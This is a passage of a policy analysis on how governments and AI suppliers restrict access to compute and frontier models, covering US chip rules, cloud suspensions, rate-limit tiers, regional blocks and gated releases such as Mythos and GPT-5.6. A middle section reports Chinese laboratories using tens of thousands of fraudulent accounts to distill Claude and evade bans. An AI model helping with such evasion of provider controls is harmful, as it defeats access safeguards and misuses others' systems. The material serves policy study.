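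Nvidia warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits, as Morales (2026) reported in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*. The law firms advised data centre operators to review how they check customers. Morrison Foerster also singled out two subjects for comments to BIS, the threshold and the method of adding linked data centres together.

Some customers and suppliers seem to have changed their plans at once. By 5 December, SemiAnalysis was tracking $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The total includes postponed contracts, which may still go ahead under a licence. SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese laboratories may train more of their models in China while continuing to run models abroad. Running a model on a large scale would still need a licence, because the threshold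 is based on the amount of computing power, whether it is used to train models or run them.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress had been trying to close the same gap. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute that gives BIS its powers, so that BIS could control remote use of a chip as well as its shipment. The House of Representatives passed an earlier version in September 2024, but the bill lapsed when that Congress ended. The House passed the current bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22.

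The bill then went to the Senate, which does not appear to have voted on it before BIS acted. Morales mentioned a bill still pending in the Senate on 17 November, probably this one.

The Act would still add to the November rule. BIS built the rule on its existing power over exports and over changes in how people abroad use exported goods, so the rule deals with overseas data centres. The Act would cover the remote use itself, wherever the chips are. It would also give BIS a stronger legal position if an operator argued in court that renting out chips it already owns is not a transfer. A future administration could withdraw the rule, much as the Trump administration withdrew the quotas, but only Congress could repeal the Act. BIS would still decide how far to use the power the Act gave it.

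### Restoring access and winning customers back

Reopening a suspended cloud account takes little work. Most of the eight days that Nayara's account was suspended went to a dispute over whether Microsoft should have suspended it.

Restoring rented AI chips may take longer than restoring email. If a provider takes 80 H100s from a customer, it loses money until it rents them to someone else. When the dispute ends, the customer may get its old quota back but find no chips available. To promise quick restoration under an agreement, a supplier would have to keep the chips free, and someone would have to pay for them.

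A suspension also does not prevent a company from using a model elsewhere if it has already trained the model on rented chips and downloaded the weights. If the supplier cuts access during training, the loss depends largely on whether the company has saved a recent copy and can resume on other machines.

Customers may also leave for good. In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, who was under US sanctions, had lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft said it had never stopped its services to the court. That autumn, the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package. Moving a large AI system is harder than changing office software, but a customer that has already paid to move has little reason to return when the first supplier lifts its restrictions. A supplier can therefore credibly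 threaten suspension more often than it can carry it out without losing customers.

### Knowing who is behind the account

A limit on a customer works only if the provider knows who the customer is. The company that signs the contract may have a parent company or may resell the computing power. The November rule therefore takes account of the customer's ultimate parent company and covers computing power provided indirectly. The January 2026 rule on older chips relied on Chinese buyers to screen their own remote users, which is weaker than a check by a company with no stake in the outcome.

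Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed know-your-customer checks for cloud compute in 2023, borrowing the idea from banking. They argued that controlling digital access is more precise than controlling chip sales, because a regulator can set the amount of compute and suspend access at any time. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud providers verify their foreign customers and report some large training runs, but the Biden administration left office without adopting the proposal. The November rule introduces part of the idea in a different way, for customers with ties to the listed countries.

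A provider can know who a customer is without knowing what the customer is doing. Microsoft knew that it was serving the Israeli defence ministry, but learned of the surveillance from journalists. Its reviewers relied on Microsoft's own business records and did not look at the ministry's data, because customers expect a cloud provider not to access their data. Similarly, to rely on the exemption for recommender systems, a data centre must be confident that a Chinese client is ranking videos or products and not training a large language model on the same chips.

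Customers can also switch suppliers. When Microsoft acted alone, the Israeli unit could turn to Amazon, another American company. A government rule prevents this by binding every supplier at once. The November rule also covers any foreign cloud that uses advanced American chips. The remaining options are clouds with non-American chips, operators willing to break US law, and smuggled hardware. AIAIAI.FYI reports SemiAnalysis's finding that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, so at least some Chinese companies have alternatives to renting abroad. The rule is too new for anyone to know how many will use them.

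### Dependent states and ordinary users

Nayara called the suspension of its services a dangerous precedent and warned of the consequences for India's energy supply. An American supplier had chosen to apply European sanctions and cut off an Indian company's services in India, and the Indian government had no part in the decision.

Microsoft had tried to reassure European customers about this kind of risk in April 2025. Smith promised that the company would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud operations in Europe. Such a promise makes the service easier to sell and the threat of suspension less useful to Washington, but it does not cover customer suspensions that Microsoft decides on itself.

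Southeast Asian governments responded mildly in public to the November rule, although they had much to lose. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021 (AsiaOne, 2026, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*), and its trade minister told operators to comply. Singapore's government said it did not condone companies using their links to Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, asked for "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). Garekar (2026) wrote in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the crackdown could "snuff out the region's data centre boom".

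They may be holding back more because they depend on American chips than because they accept the rule. The US government is telling data centre operators in Johor which foreign companies they may serve, and it reserves the right to penalise Malaysia if too many of them disobey. A government that wants more chips next year has good reason to keep its complaints private.

How much a cut in access harms other people depends partly on how customers organise their accounts. Microsoft could disable only a few of the Israeli ministry's subscriptions because the ministry had several. If a government ran its hospitals, schools and weapons research through one subscription, the provider could not cut off the weapons research without also affecting the hospitals and schools. An agreement that allowed suspensions could require members to keep those uses in separate accounts, which would also make inspection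 easier.

Separate accounts would not protect everyone. If a Malaysian operator rents too much capacity to one Chinese client without a licence and BIS stops the operator's chip supply, local companies on the same cloud will have to keep using ageing hardware, though they may not know that the Chinese client exists.

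## Rate limits, usage tiers and regional blocks on model services

Developers of frontier models cap how much text each API customer may process per minute, and they turn away customers from certain countries. The caps are commercial tools for sharing limited capacity, and no government appears to have used them to pressure another.

### Counting requests and tokens

Language models read and write text in tokens, each typically a word or part of a word. Providers use tokens to set both prices and usage limits. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a guide for organisations that use its Claude models, describes separate per-minute limits on requests, tokens sent to the model (input) and tokens the model writes (output). A customer that exceeds any limit gets an error message, often with the number of seconds to wait before trying again.

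The allowance refills continuously instead of resetting each minute. A limit of 60 requests per minute may therefore work as one request per second, and if a customer sends 20 at once, some may fail. Text that the model has recently processed and stored doesn't count towards the input limit, so two customers with equal limits can get very different amounts of work done. If 80% of a customer's input is stored text, a limit of two million tokens per minute lets that customer process ten million.

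Anthropic also caps what most customers can spend in a calendar month. A customer that reaches a per-minute limit only has to slow down, but one that reaches the monthly cap loses access until the first of the next month unless it gets a higher limit. OpenAI has similar limits, some of which are daily, and also restricts customers whose traffic grows too fast. Subscriptions to chatbots and coding tools have allowances that cover longer periods. In August 2025, Anthropic added weekly limits for Claude subscribers to its existing five-hour limits, partly because some people were running its coding tool around the clock.

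### The cost of dropping a tier

Anthropic sorts its API customers into tiers called Start, Build and Scale, according to their usage history and the standing of their accounts. New customers may begin below Start, with lower limits, while Anthropic checks for fraud. Customers that need more than Scale offers can negotiate their own terms. The published limits for Claude Fable 5.x, Anthropic's most capable line on general sale, are:

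| Limit | Start | Build | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | 4,000 | 10,000 | 13,000 |
| Input tokens per minute | 500,000 | 1,500,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Output tokens per minute | 100,000 | 300,000 | 800,000 |
| Monthly spending, all models | $500 | $1,000 | $200,000 |

A customer that dropped from Scale to Build would lose 23% of its requests per minute and 62.5% of its tokens. For a large customer, the 99.5% cut in its spending cap would matter far more. At an illustrative price of $25 per million output tokens, ignoring input costs, a Scale customer running at full speed would reach its monthly cap after about a week. On Build, the same customer would reach its lower cap in a little over two hours and then have no service for the rest of the month.

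Dropping a customer from Build to Start is a milder step that halves the spending cap and cuts tokens per minute by two-thirds. The tiers are therefore uneven as a scale of penalties. Anthropic designed them for growing businesses, and its guide explains how customers move up but has no procedure for moving one down as a punishment.

A supplier that wanted smaller steps than the tiers allow could set a limit for each customer, as Anthropic already does for its largest accounts. Anthropic could also lower the limit for one model alone, because Fable and the cheaper Opus 5.5 have separate limits. Work that can wait has separate limits too, so a supplier could slow down a customer's urgent requests without affecting its overnight processing.

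Small cuts to a rate limit may not affect most customers. If a Scale customer never sends more than 3 million input tokens per minute, lowering its limit from 4 million to 3.6 million changes nothing. To reduce what a customer gets by 10%, the supplier would have to base the new limit on the customer's recent use. The customer would see the cut immediately, because each response from Anthropic's servers includes the current limit. But Anthropic promises no minimum level of service, so it could also serve a customer more slowly without changing the limit.

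Customers can also divide their own allowance. Anthropic lets an organisation split its account into workspaces and give each a limit below the organisation's own. A government whose total allowance had shrunk could use these limits to protect its hospitals' access, or to protect the research programme that caused the dispute and leave the hospitals with less. The supplier could choose which to protect only if the two had separate accounts.

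### Rate limits as pressure on a country

OpenAI says it sets limits to prevent abuse (such as flooding the service with requests), give customers fair access and manage the load on its servers. Anthropic gives much the same reasons, and neither company mentions foreign policy. When the US government restricted access to two Claude models in June 2026, the result was a suspension rather than a lower limit.

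One obstacle to using rate limits this way is that providers set them for each organisation, with no national total like the diffusion rule's. A supplier would have to find every account in the country and lower its limit. If 200 organisations each lost 10% of their allowance, the national total would recover once about 20 more signed up at the normal rate, even if all of them were genuine new businesses. A lasting cut would need a ceiling shared by all the country's accounts. Providers could probably build one, since they already make several models share one limit within an account.

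As with cloud suspensions, customers can go elsewhere if only one company limits access. They can buy Claude through several cloud platforms as well as from Anthropic, and if they find it too slow, they can try an OpenAI or Google model.

A supplier can restore a rate limit at once by changing a setting, provided it still has the capacity. OpenAI advises customers that have reached a million input tokens per minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, a customer would need about an hour to return from one million tokens per minute to four million.

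### OpenAI blocks traffic from China

In June 2024, OpenAI gave developers in China about two weeks' warning that it would block their access to its API. Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) gave the cutoff date as 9 July and listed North Korea, Iran and Russia among the other countries OpenAI did not support.

An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company was taking "additional steps to block API traffic" from regions where it did not support access, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). The statement did not explain why China was unsupported. Alibaba and Zhipu, two Chinese companies with their own models, immediately invited OpenAI's customers to switch. Microsoft said at the time that eligible Chinese customers could still use OpenAI's models through Azure, so the block restricted OpenAI's direct sales more than access to its models.

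The warnings also reached people who were trying to obey the rules. The technology news site The Decoder described a developer who received one and then blocked traffic from unsupported regions. The developer used several API keys (the codes that identify a customer's programs) and could not tell which one had triggered the warning. After repeated questions, OpenAI's support staff said the requests came from China or Hong Kong. The source was apparently an application that carried about 5% of the developer's traffic.

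OpenAI's products remained unavailable in China in September 2025, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

### Anthropic adds a test of ownership

Anthropic already refused customers in China, but Chinese companies could still sign up through subsidiaries elsewhere. On 4 September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) announced terms of service that bar any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported jurisdiction, wherever it operates. This includes any organisation in which companies based in unsupported regions own more than 50%, directly or indirectly.

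Anthropic gave fuller reasons than OpenAI had. It said companies controlled by authoritarian states may have to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even if their staff object. It also said these companies could use Claude to build products that end up serving foreign militaries, or to improve their own models and compete with American ones. The last reason is commercial as well as strategic, but the ban also cost Anthropic sales. An executive told the Financial Times the loss would be in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

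OpenAI blocked Chinese traffic a year before Anthropic blocked sales to Chinese firms, though Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called Anthropic's move the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China. OpenAI's block was based on where traffic came from, so it didn't cover a Chinese company's office in Singapore.

The 50% line doesn't settle whether some companies are blocked. Russia is an unsupported country, and its oil company Rosneft owns 49% of Nayara Energy, the Indian refiner that lost its Microsoft accounts. Anthropic would have to decide whether Rosneft controls Nayara in some other way. The test also doesn't cover individuals, and Anthropic had no way to separate its users by nationality when the June 2026 order made nationality matter.

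Under both regional blocks, a customer gets either full access or none, whereas a graded system might offer barred customers a slower service or an older model. Neither company tied its block to a particular act by the Chinese government, so Beijing has no specific step it could take to have the block lifted.

### Millions of exchanges through false accounts

The main evidence on how well these blocks work comes from the companies that impose them. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Developers routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic's terms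 forbid customers to copy Claude this way.

OpenAI made a similar accusation the same month in a memo to a US House committee. According to Yusuf Mahmood's written testimony to that committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of stealing American AI capabilities.

Anthropic's later figures were much larger. In a letter dated 10 June and seen by Reuters, it accused operators linked to Alibaba of more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, through almost 25,000 accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven laboratories based in China and gave totals for five of them:

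| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The September total for Alibaba overlaps with the total in the June letter, so the two cannot be added together. The September total alone is more than nine times the February total for three laboratories. Some of that increase may reflect better detection, but it is hard to believe that Anthropic's controls were keeping these companies out.

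Some ordinary users in China were probably getting Claude's answers too. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in one ten-day period, without the customers' knowledge.

Lower rate limits would have done little to prevent this. The February figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account. At the peak, Anthropic counted nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts linked to Alibaba, which is less than one exchange per account per minute. The lowest standard limit that Anthropic now publishes for the models involved is 1,000 requests per minute. A limit tight enough to stop such accounts would also have stopped most legitimate customers.

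### Denials, bans and threats of sanctions

Anthropic attributes the campaigns to particular laboratories with "high confidence". It has a commercial interest in the accusations, because they support its case for tighter controls on Chinese rivals. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the June letter.

The US government has backed the general charge. On 22 July, Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026) reported that the White House had accused Moonshot of improperly using Anthropic's Fable model to create its Kimi K3, and had threatened sanctions. In September, the NSA and two other US security agencies issued an advisory on Chinese distillation. It named six companies and estimated the material taken since 2024 at billions of tokens, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). One of the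 six, StepFun, is not on Anthropic's list of seven, which suggests the agencies did not rely on Anthropic alone.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations after the White House's statement about Moonshot. In a note on its *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed that the ministry denied Chinese companies had distilled American models but also called distillation widespread in both countries. Distillation is widespread in both, but that doesn't settle the dispute, which is about copying a competitor's model without permission.

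Anthropic responded to the February campaigns by improving its detection, sharing information with other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities, and tightening checks on the types of account that fraudsters used most. By September, it was trying to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts so that it could ban them all at once. It could demand proof of identity from suspicious users, and banned those who failed to provide it. It also changed its models so that their answers would be less useful for training.

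These measures had mixed results. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts linked to Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to other accounts. According to Anthropic, Zhipu eventually gave up trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills because of that model's safeguards, but then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model. A supplier that reduces access by degrees may therefore shift copying to the older models it leaves available, or to competitors that don't apply the same limits.

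Anthropic had limited legal recourse at first. *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported in June that US export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. Anthropic could ban an account for breaking its terms, but it needed the government to penalise the laboratory behind the account.

### Answers that stay with the customer

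When a supplier cuts off a model service, the customer keeps the answers it has already received, but most customers need new ones. A hospital that uses Claude to summarise patient records, for example, needs new summaries every day, so it is affected within minutes.

Cutting off a laboratory after it has collected a model's answers to train its own would slow its next round of copying without undoing the last one. Anthropic found in its own experiments that this kind of training, called distillation, can significantly improve a model with fewer exchanges than the accused laboratories had gathered. If a laboratory publishes the resulting model as open weights, customers the supplier has cut off can run that model instead.

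Anthropic argues that chip controls still help here, because copying on this scale and training on the results both require advanced chips. If so, a chip quota could limit what a laboratory does with answers it has already collected, which the provider cannot take back.

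## New models held back for selected users: Claude Mythos and GPT-5.6

A supplier can also choose who gets its newest model and leave everyone else with an older or more restricted one. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this in 2026 to keep hackers from using their new models. Neither company had a dispute with a foreign government, but the US government soon helped choose the recipients, and several US allies had to wait for access.

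### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to put it on general sale. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair such flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

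Anthropic chose the first recipients itself. It named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On 2 June, after working with the US government and others, it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the main criterion as how much damage an attack on an organisation's software could do. For most of the new partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner also had to meet security requirements before it got the model.

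There was no formal way to apply. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Being left out was a commercial problem as well as a technical one for a security company, since its competitors might be using a much better tool.

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Anthropic had originally thought that no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 passed risky requests about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Existing users of Mythos Preview could upgrade to Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions. A US order then suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 until late June.

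In August, Anthropic widened access in another way, by running Mythos 5 inside its own code-scanning product and arranging for security companies to build the model into theirs. Customers receive a list of flaws or a suggested repair but cannot instruct the model themselves. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards an attack.

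### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI was already vetting security researchers and organisations under a programme called Daybreak. Those it approved could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions. The main benefit was that it refused fewer requests, as the two versions differed little in ability. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, compared with 81.8% for ordinary GPT-5.5.

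In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two levels of access. Daybreak Blue offers the general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. Daybreak Red adds models for more sensitive tasks, such as confirming that an attacker could exploit a flaw (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI expands Daybreak with specialist cyber model*). OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely, a criterion that leaves OpenAI a lot of room for judgement.

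### The government asks OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to everyone. In June, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked it to start with a small group the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had abilities like those of Mythos.

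The limited release began on 26 June with about 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026), which cited Bloomberg. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported, but nobody published the criteria. In practice, OpenAI sent names to the government and received feedback on them, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026).

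OpenAI complied but objected publicly in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). It argued that this kind of process kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and global partners, and should not become the "long-term default". It had agreed because it thought complying was the surest way to a general release within weeks. Hours later, Anthropic announced that it could again offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026).

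The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation then tested GPT-5.6, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with the Commerce and Treasury secretaries and said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks. The public got access to the model on 9 July, 13 days after the first partners.

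### Who decides?

On 17 July, CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter in reporting that the Trump administration was now dictating which companies and other bodies could use the latest frontier models (reprinted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen their own partners. One source said that Gold Eagle, a new government programme for finding and fixing software flaws, would put the White House in charge of approving recipients. Future releases through Project Glasswing and Daybreak would need explicit government approval for each partner.

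A White House official denied that the government approves releases and told CNBC that decisions on their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". An official had made the same denial nine days earlier in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which reported that GPT-5.6 had received a "green light". The official said, "No such permission is required or granted," and pointed to an executive order of 2 June that rules out compulsory licensing of AI models.

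The denial may be legally accurate, but Altman's memo supports CNBC's account of what happened in practice. So do Anthropic's current rules, under which the US government helps review every application for the least restricted access to Mythos. OpenAI could in theory have refused the request in June, but the administration had just forced its main competitor to withdraw two models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* concluded that the government had gained "de facto distribution authority" without any legislation. That is a fair description of the early releases, but it goes too far for models on general sale, which anyone in a supported country can buy.

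Outsiders still cannot see how the selection works. In August, the White House finished a voluntary framework for reviewing new models but decided not to publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller AI developers were unhappy because they did not know which models the framework covered or which "trusted partners" would get early access. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* said trusted-partner status might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the position of foreign governments was also unclear.

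Critics see this as de facto licensing. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called it an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that the release of GPT-5.6 had formalised government approval. Roytburg and Nolan noted that without published criteria or a way to appeal, the government could discriminate between companies, and those it disfavoured would have no legal recourse.

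The secrecy would also be a problem if a supplier withheld early access to enforce an international agreement. An excluded country could not tell whether it was being punished, had failed a security check or was still waiting for an answer, so the penalty would be unlikely to change its government's behaviour.

### Allies left waiting

The European Union was still asking for Mythos in July. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the EU wanted to intensify its talks with Anthropic and was using GPT-5.5-Cyber, an older model from another supplier, in the meantime. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) pointed out that the EU and several European governments had just joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of AI hardware and critical minerals.

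Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should be part of the process. He wanted countries to apply similar standards together, "rather than having something that gets imposed". A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for the Canadian AI company Cohere, said governments were deciding to work with American suppliers where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere stands to gain from that, but CSIS had warned of the same reaction to chip quotas.

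Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests leading models before release by voluntary agreement with their developers. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only, and the institute did not get it. A senior US official said the government wanted to secure American systems first. Anthropic said it was working with the government to include more domestic and foreign partners as quickly as possible.

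Withholding the model from the institute may have hurt Anthropic too, because the institute looks for dangerous behaviour and weak safeguards, which Anthropic and its American customers would presumably want to know about. Project Glasswing's foreign members also had no access to Mythos 5.1 at first, only a few months after Anthropic had extended the project to more than 15 countries. A supplier can shrink the list of recipients with each new model without formally withdrawing anyone's existing access.

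### One model, two versions

By November, the division was simpler. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single model under two names. Anyone can buy Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2. The price had also fallen, from $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview to $8.

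Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access for security work:

| Level | Typical work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised test attacks | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

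Applicants for every level must prove their identity, describe their work and confirm that they have certain security controls. The Red Team level also requires evidence of experience, such as professional certificates or a past test report. For Specialized access, an organisation must show that it has permission to test critical systems and explain what the Red Team level prevents it from doing. Members of Project Glasswing moved to the Specialized level in October. An applicant that qualifies only for a lower level gets that level while Anthropic considers the rest of its application.

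Anthropic could also use these levels to reduce a customer's access step by step. It reserves the right to "review, narrow, or withdraw" access if it sees activity that breaks its policies, so it could move a customer from Specialized to Red Team, then to Defense, and finally to Fable 5.2 alone. Of the measures for reducing access to AI models, this comes closest to a graded penalty for misconduct. However, it applies to one organisation at a time, and a government that had broken a treaty might not have applied for access.

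### What a withheld generation is worth

Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one index. In November 2026, it put Fable 5.2 at 174 and the previous best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at 169. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, which gives a rough value in time for the difference:

5 points ÷ 14 points per year ≈ 0.36 years, or a little over four months

A customer that could use every model except the newest would therefore have been about four months behind. The estimate depends on one pair of models from different companies, and on a trend that Fable 5.2 exceeded. It also assumes that every supplier withholds its best model. Epoch found on 17 November, eight days after Fable 5.2 came out, that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it. If only Anthropic had withheld its model from a country, customers there could soon have bought a similar model from OpenAI.

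The loss also varies a great deal with the task and with what else the supplier leaves on sale. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* includes results for the previous generation and for Opus 5.5, the cheaper model that Anthropic recommends for most everyday work:

| Test | Previous generation (5.1) | Opus 5.5 | Newest generation (5.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (FrontierCode 2.0) | 32.4% | 45.5% | 49.1% |
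| Business tasks (AutomationBench) | 31.4% | 42.5% | 51.4% |
| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 17.9% | 21.3% | 41.3% |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam, with tools) | 65.6% | 67.7% | 74.2% |
| Cybersecurity (CyScenarioBench) | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |

The cybersecurity scores are for Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 without its safeguards, and Mythos 5.2. The other scores are for the Fable versions and for Opus with its safeguards on.

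A programmer without Fable 5.2 could use Opus 5.5 and lose less than four percentage points. Someone relying on AI to complete whole freelance projects would see the success rate fall by about half. For the restriction to noticeably affect programming, Anthropic would have to withhold Opus 5.5 too. In cybersecurity, Opus 5.5, the cheaper model, beat the previous generation's restricted model once Anthropic removed its safeguards, which suggests that a capability would be hard to withhold for long.

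Selling a customer Fable but not Mythos is a much narrower restriction. On a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Most customers would never notice the difference, but those working on security or biology would, because Fable's safeguards pass many of their questions to older models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* names Opus 4.8 as the model that receives cybersecurity questions and Opus 5 as the one for biology. A supplier could use the same technique to withhold other sensitive capabilities from a country while leaving its hospitals and schools with nearly complete service.

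### Open-weight substitutes

Customers who are denied the newest model could also turn to open-weight models, many of which are Chinese. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, estimated that China was about six months behind the United States in frontier AI, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months.

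The Chinese company Moonshot was faster than that, at least in general ability. On 17 July, 38 days after Fable 5 went on sale, it presented Kimi K3. CNBC reported that the model had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6 and beat them on at least one test. The investor David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, blamed American restrictions, writing, "This is how you lose the AI race." But the restrictions had delayed GPT-5.6 by only about two weeks, so they can't explain much of Moonshot's progress. The White House attributed K3 partly to misuse of Fable.

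Moonshot's models seem to have taken longer to catch up in hacking. Its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 81% on a hacking test in October, up from 33% for its predecessor, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). It would have scored 90.5% if Moonshot had not removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. A month later, K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

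These gaps limit how many generations a supplier can withhold before customers switch. Suppose open-weight models trail the frontier by six months, or about seven points on Epoch's index. A customer denied one generation would be five points behind and would still do best with the supplier's older model. If the supplier withheld a second generation with the same five-point gain, the customer would be ten points behind and better off with an open-weight model. Justen's suggestion of offering models one to three generations behind the best would then work only for the first generation. If the gap were a year, or 14 points, the supplier could withhold two generations without giving the customer a reason to leave.

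Some customers would stay longer because they distrust Chinese models or lack the hardware to run them. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment expected Chinese models to be an attractive back-up for some applications, but told Axios that no other country was close to the United States in building data centres or producing chips. A supplier that controls both chips and models could also limit the use of substitutes, since a country with few chips cannot run an open-weight model for millions of users.

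### Widening access and taking it back

Holding a model back is easier than recalling it, and access is as easy to restore as to withhold. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview on servers that it or its cloud partners controlled, and expanded access from about 50 organisations to about 200 in two months. It could have stopped expanding if the first group had caused trouble.

The supplier cannot undo the delay for those who waited or take back what the chosen users gained. An organisation that waited nine weeks for a Mythos-class model went that long with flaws that others were already finding and repairing. The first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and would have kept their repaired software even if Anthropic had cut them off the next day.

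A short list of vetted organisations is also harder to infiltrate than a service open to anyone with a credit card, though Chinese laboratories could still copy from the general version. If one of those laboratories publishes the weights of a model that can do what Mythos does, nobody can withdraw them, and Anthropic's list will no longer keep that ability from attackers.

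## The US order that suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

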